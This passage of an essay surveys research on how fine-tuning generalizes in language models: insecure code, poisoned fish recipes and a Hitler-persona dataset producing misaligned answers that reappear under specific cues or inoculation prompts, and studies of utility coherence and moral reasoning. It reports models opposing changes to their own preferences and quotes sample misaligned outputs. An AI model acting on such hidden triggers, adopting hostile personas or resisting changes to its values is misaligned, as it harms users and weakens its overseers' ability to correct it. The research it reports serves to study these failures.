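An instruction that keeps a lesson from spreading may only confine it to certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching. On ordinary questions, these models gave almost no misaligned answers, as Betley's team had reported. But when the questioner mentioned preparing materials for a class and said the request was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this added context. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3 percent of answers misaligned.

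Giving an innocent reason for the insecure code therefore did not make training on it harmless for GPT-4.1. When someone asked for its opinion on gender roles, saying they were preparing a class, it sometimes answered that women belong in the kitchen. Understanding the training examples as help for a teacher would not explain this answer.

The same thing happened with other methods that developers might use to clean up a model.

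| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave sensible replies to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

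The recipes fit both "poison people who eat fish" and "be malicious when the sea comes up", but only the second would apply to a boring fishing trip. The model had learned to do more kinds of harm than the recipes contained, though still only when fish or the sea was mentioned.

Inoculation left similar gaps. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant, then tested it with other instructions. The instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, but had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that their inoculated models could become hostile when told "You write secure code".

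In another case, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of replies when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an added inoculation instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1 percent of replies. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the name appeared in nearly all replies.

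The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made some of the models take on the Hitler persona again. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which should have prevented it if training had taught the models to take on the persona only when somebody wanted an unexpected character. The models seem to have responded partly to the familiar words and not only to the instruction's meaning. The effect varied widely between training runs, and the persona was much harder to trigger by accident when training used a differently worded inoculation instruction.

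Training closer to Anthropic's reduced the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers. When they repeated the exact instruction during testing, 11.6 percent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. This fits the surprise account, since the answers a model gives to an instruction are rarely ones it would rate as unlikely given that instruction. But the approach didn't reliably help a second model, Qwen3-32B.

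Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers in the training data also reduced the misalignment without removing it. This comes close to testing whether an explanation changes what a model learns from a behaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning, not good reasons with bad ones. To find out whether "don't do this, because it hurts people" teaches a model more than "don't do this", a developer would need to vary the reason while keeping the behaviour the same.

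### Coherent on a fixed list

There is evidence that large models choose quite consistently, even though a model that is friendly on the road and malicious at sea doesn't seem to have one set of values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the options to reduce the influence of their order.

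They then looked for a utility function that could account for the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ around it, and the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the probability is one half. The further apart they are, the more reliably the model should choose the better one.

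Larger models fitted this description better. They also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. For the largest models, these occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. In small invented scenarios, larger models put a higher value on situations likely to lead to good ones, as an agent with instrumental values would. They were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences had changed.

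Some of the values that emerged from the choices would have been hard to learn by asking. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, but it might deny this preference if asked. The vain man, by contrast, can state his value but hasn't yet faced the choices that would test it.

A utility function that fits 500 outcomes doesn't determine how a model will rank another one. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore made outcomes from the same list gradually better or worse. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, which together with the original formed a seven-step ladder. MINT Lab's slides about the study, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, give the example "A human is happy for ten minutes". The person feels a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom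 of this ladder and is happier than they have ever been at the top.

The researchers first asked models to choose between two steps of the same ladder. On average, the models picked the higher step 97.3 percent of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each step and 30 fixed alternatives from other ladders or topics, asking each question 20 times. One alternative to the happiness ladder was saving an alligator from death. A model may reasonably prefer either, but it should not become less likely to choose happiness over saving the alligator as the amount of happiness increases.

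GLM-4.5-Hybrid did so twice. It chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than mild happiness, and the greatest happiness less often than the second greatest. Across all models and ladders, only 59.5 percent of sequences went from the bottom step to the top without a dip.

The gap between 97.3 and 59.5 percent is less serious than it looks, because the first figure counts single choices and the second counts sequences in which six steps in a row must go the right way. If each step independently went the right way 92 percent of the time, about 61 percent of sequences would have no dip. The researchers had also used another model to discard ladders whose order was unclear, leaving 100 of the original 146, so the models were bound to do well on the first test.

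Most dips were probably small, because a smooth curve that never falls could account for nearly all of the variation in the models' answers, with an average fit of 0.93 out of 1. The models responded to how good the outcome was, but not reliably from one step to the next.

Forced choices may also make some models look more confused than they are. A model with a preferential gap between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life may still have it when the happiness is slightly more intense, so its answers can switch back and forth as the intensity increases without contradicting any real preference. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually chose very decisively, but because the researchers had turned off random variation in the answers, a model with no preference could give the same arbitrary answer each time.

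### Size and reasoning

*Utility Engineering* predicts that larger models should do better on the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and several other models, some of them both with and without time to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model's choices had no dip.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
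| GPT-5.4-Nano, the smallest of the three | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest of the three | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 did best in its family, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model, scored 60 percent without reasoning. Companies often train their small models on the output of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest this might make the small ones more coherent. This training practice also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

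Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models, and it helped the three GPT models the most. But a model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human gets, also receives a perfect score, because its sequences never dip. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its choices changed very little from one step to the next. With reasoning on, only 58 percent of its sequences showed a statistically clear rise, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also made clear rises less common for each of the GPT models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models choosing the alligator regardless of the human's happiness, which is coherent but doesn't show that they handle degrees of happiness well.

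A version of GLM-4.5 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant scored only 10.1 percent. The slides from MINT Lab present this as strong support for the view that such a model contains many possible characters and that later training selects among them, which would also explain how training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can bring out a hostile character. But the low score is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers measured this model's preferences from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, and a smooth rising curve fitted these preferences about as well as it fitted the best assistants' choices, so the many dips in them may have been tiny.

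The scores also varied by topic. With reasoning on, models were consistent 89 percent of the time about the survival of people and animals (four of the 100 ladders) but 39 percent of the time about personal freedom (three ladders). Ajayi and colleagues suggest the models may be faithfully reproducing human disagreement. That could be right, though both topics had very few ladders.

### Reasons before and after a decision

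A model's written reasons might show directly what it values. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, collected such reasons from a range of models. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups differed in features such as age, gender, fitness and number. The models had to reason before deciding in one condition and give their reasons after deciding in the other.

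Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight concerned consequences, such as saving the most lives or saving the people with the longest to live, and eight concerned principles, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers subtracted the share of principled reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. A score of 1 would mean that all the reasons concerned consequences, and −1 that they all concerned principles.

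| | Reasons given before deciding | Reasons given after deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences minus principles | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| How often the model saved the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The models that reasoned first therefore saved the larger group more often, even though they talked less about consequences.

Samway and colleagues summarize this as a shift from rules beforehand to consequences afterwards, but the reasons given beforehand were close to evenly split. If every reason belongs to one of the two kinds, the share concerning consequences rose from about 53 percent before a decision to about 62 percent afterwards. On average, principles were more common than consequences beforehand only in the dilemmas about gender and social status. The two figures come from separate conditions, so no model changed its reasons about a decision it had already explained.

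The reasons models gave before choosing predicted their choices better than the reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training, perhaps between doctors and usefulness, and then constructs a justification. The people in the park did something similar when they defended opinions they had never held, though nobody had tampered with the models' answers.

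Even the reasons a model gives beforehand don't settle what it values. Models that often mentioned saving the most lives tended to save the larger group, and so did models that often mentioned treating everyone equally. Wanting to minimize deaths and believing that every life counts the same are both reasons to save five people over one. The classification puts the former under consequences and the latter under principles, but choosing to save the five doesn't show which of them a model holds.

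Naming the value behind an option can also change a model's choice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares models' decisions in everyday dilemmas before and after the prompt states which values support each action. Larger models generally changed their decisions less often. A model that changes its decision may have learned something about the option, or it may be responding only to a word such as "honesty".

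### Generalizing and adopting

These experiments show how training generalizes, but none shows a model deliberately adopting a value. Researchers trained the models on examples, and the models then behaved differently in new situations. Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis and Ruthenis's value compilation also require an agent to interpret its own behaviour and adopt the purpose it finds. The models trained on insecure code may have become hostile without doing either.

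Some evidence supports the first part of that process. Tan and colleagues mention an earlier finding that models with a hidden trigger will agree that their behaviour depends on an unusual feature of the user's message. A model can therefore sometimes describe a habit that nobody has described to it, but this doesn't show that it wants what the habit seems to aim at.

The mathematics examples in which honesty and flattery looked the same would make a good test. Researchers could train a model on them, show it a sample of its own answers and ask what it had been trying to do. The reply might be "to encourage people" or "to confirm correct solutions". They could then let the model write that conclusion into its own standing instructions and see how it responds to a user who is wrong. To distinguish adopting a value from obeying an instruction, they would also need to give a second copy the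 same conclusion as an order from someone else, and check whether the first copy kept acting on it longer after a user asked each to stop.
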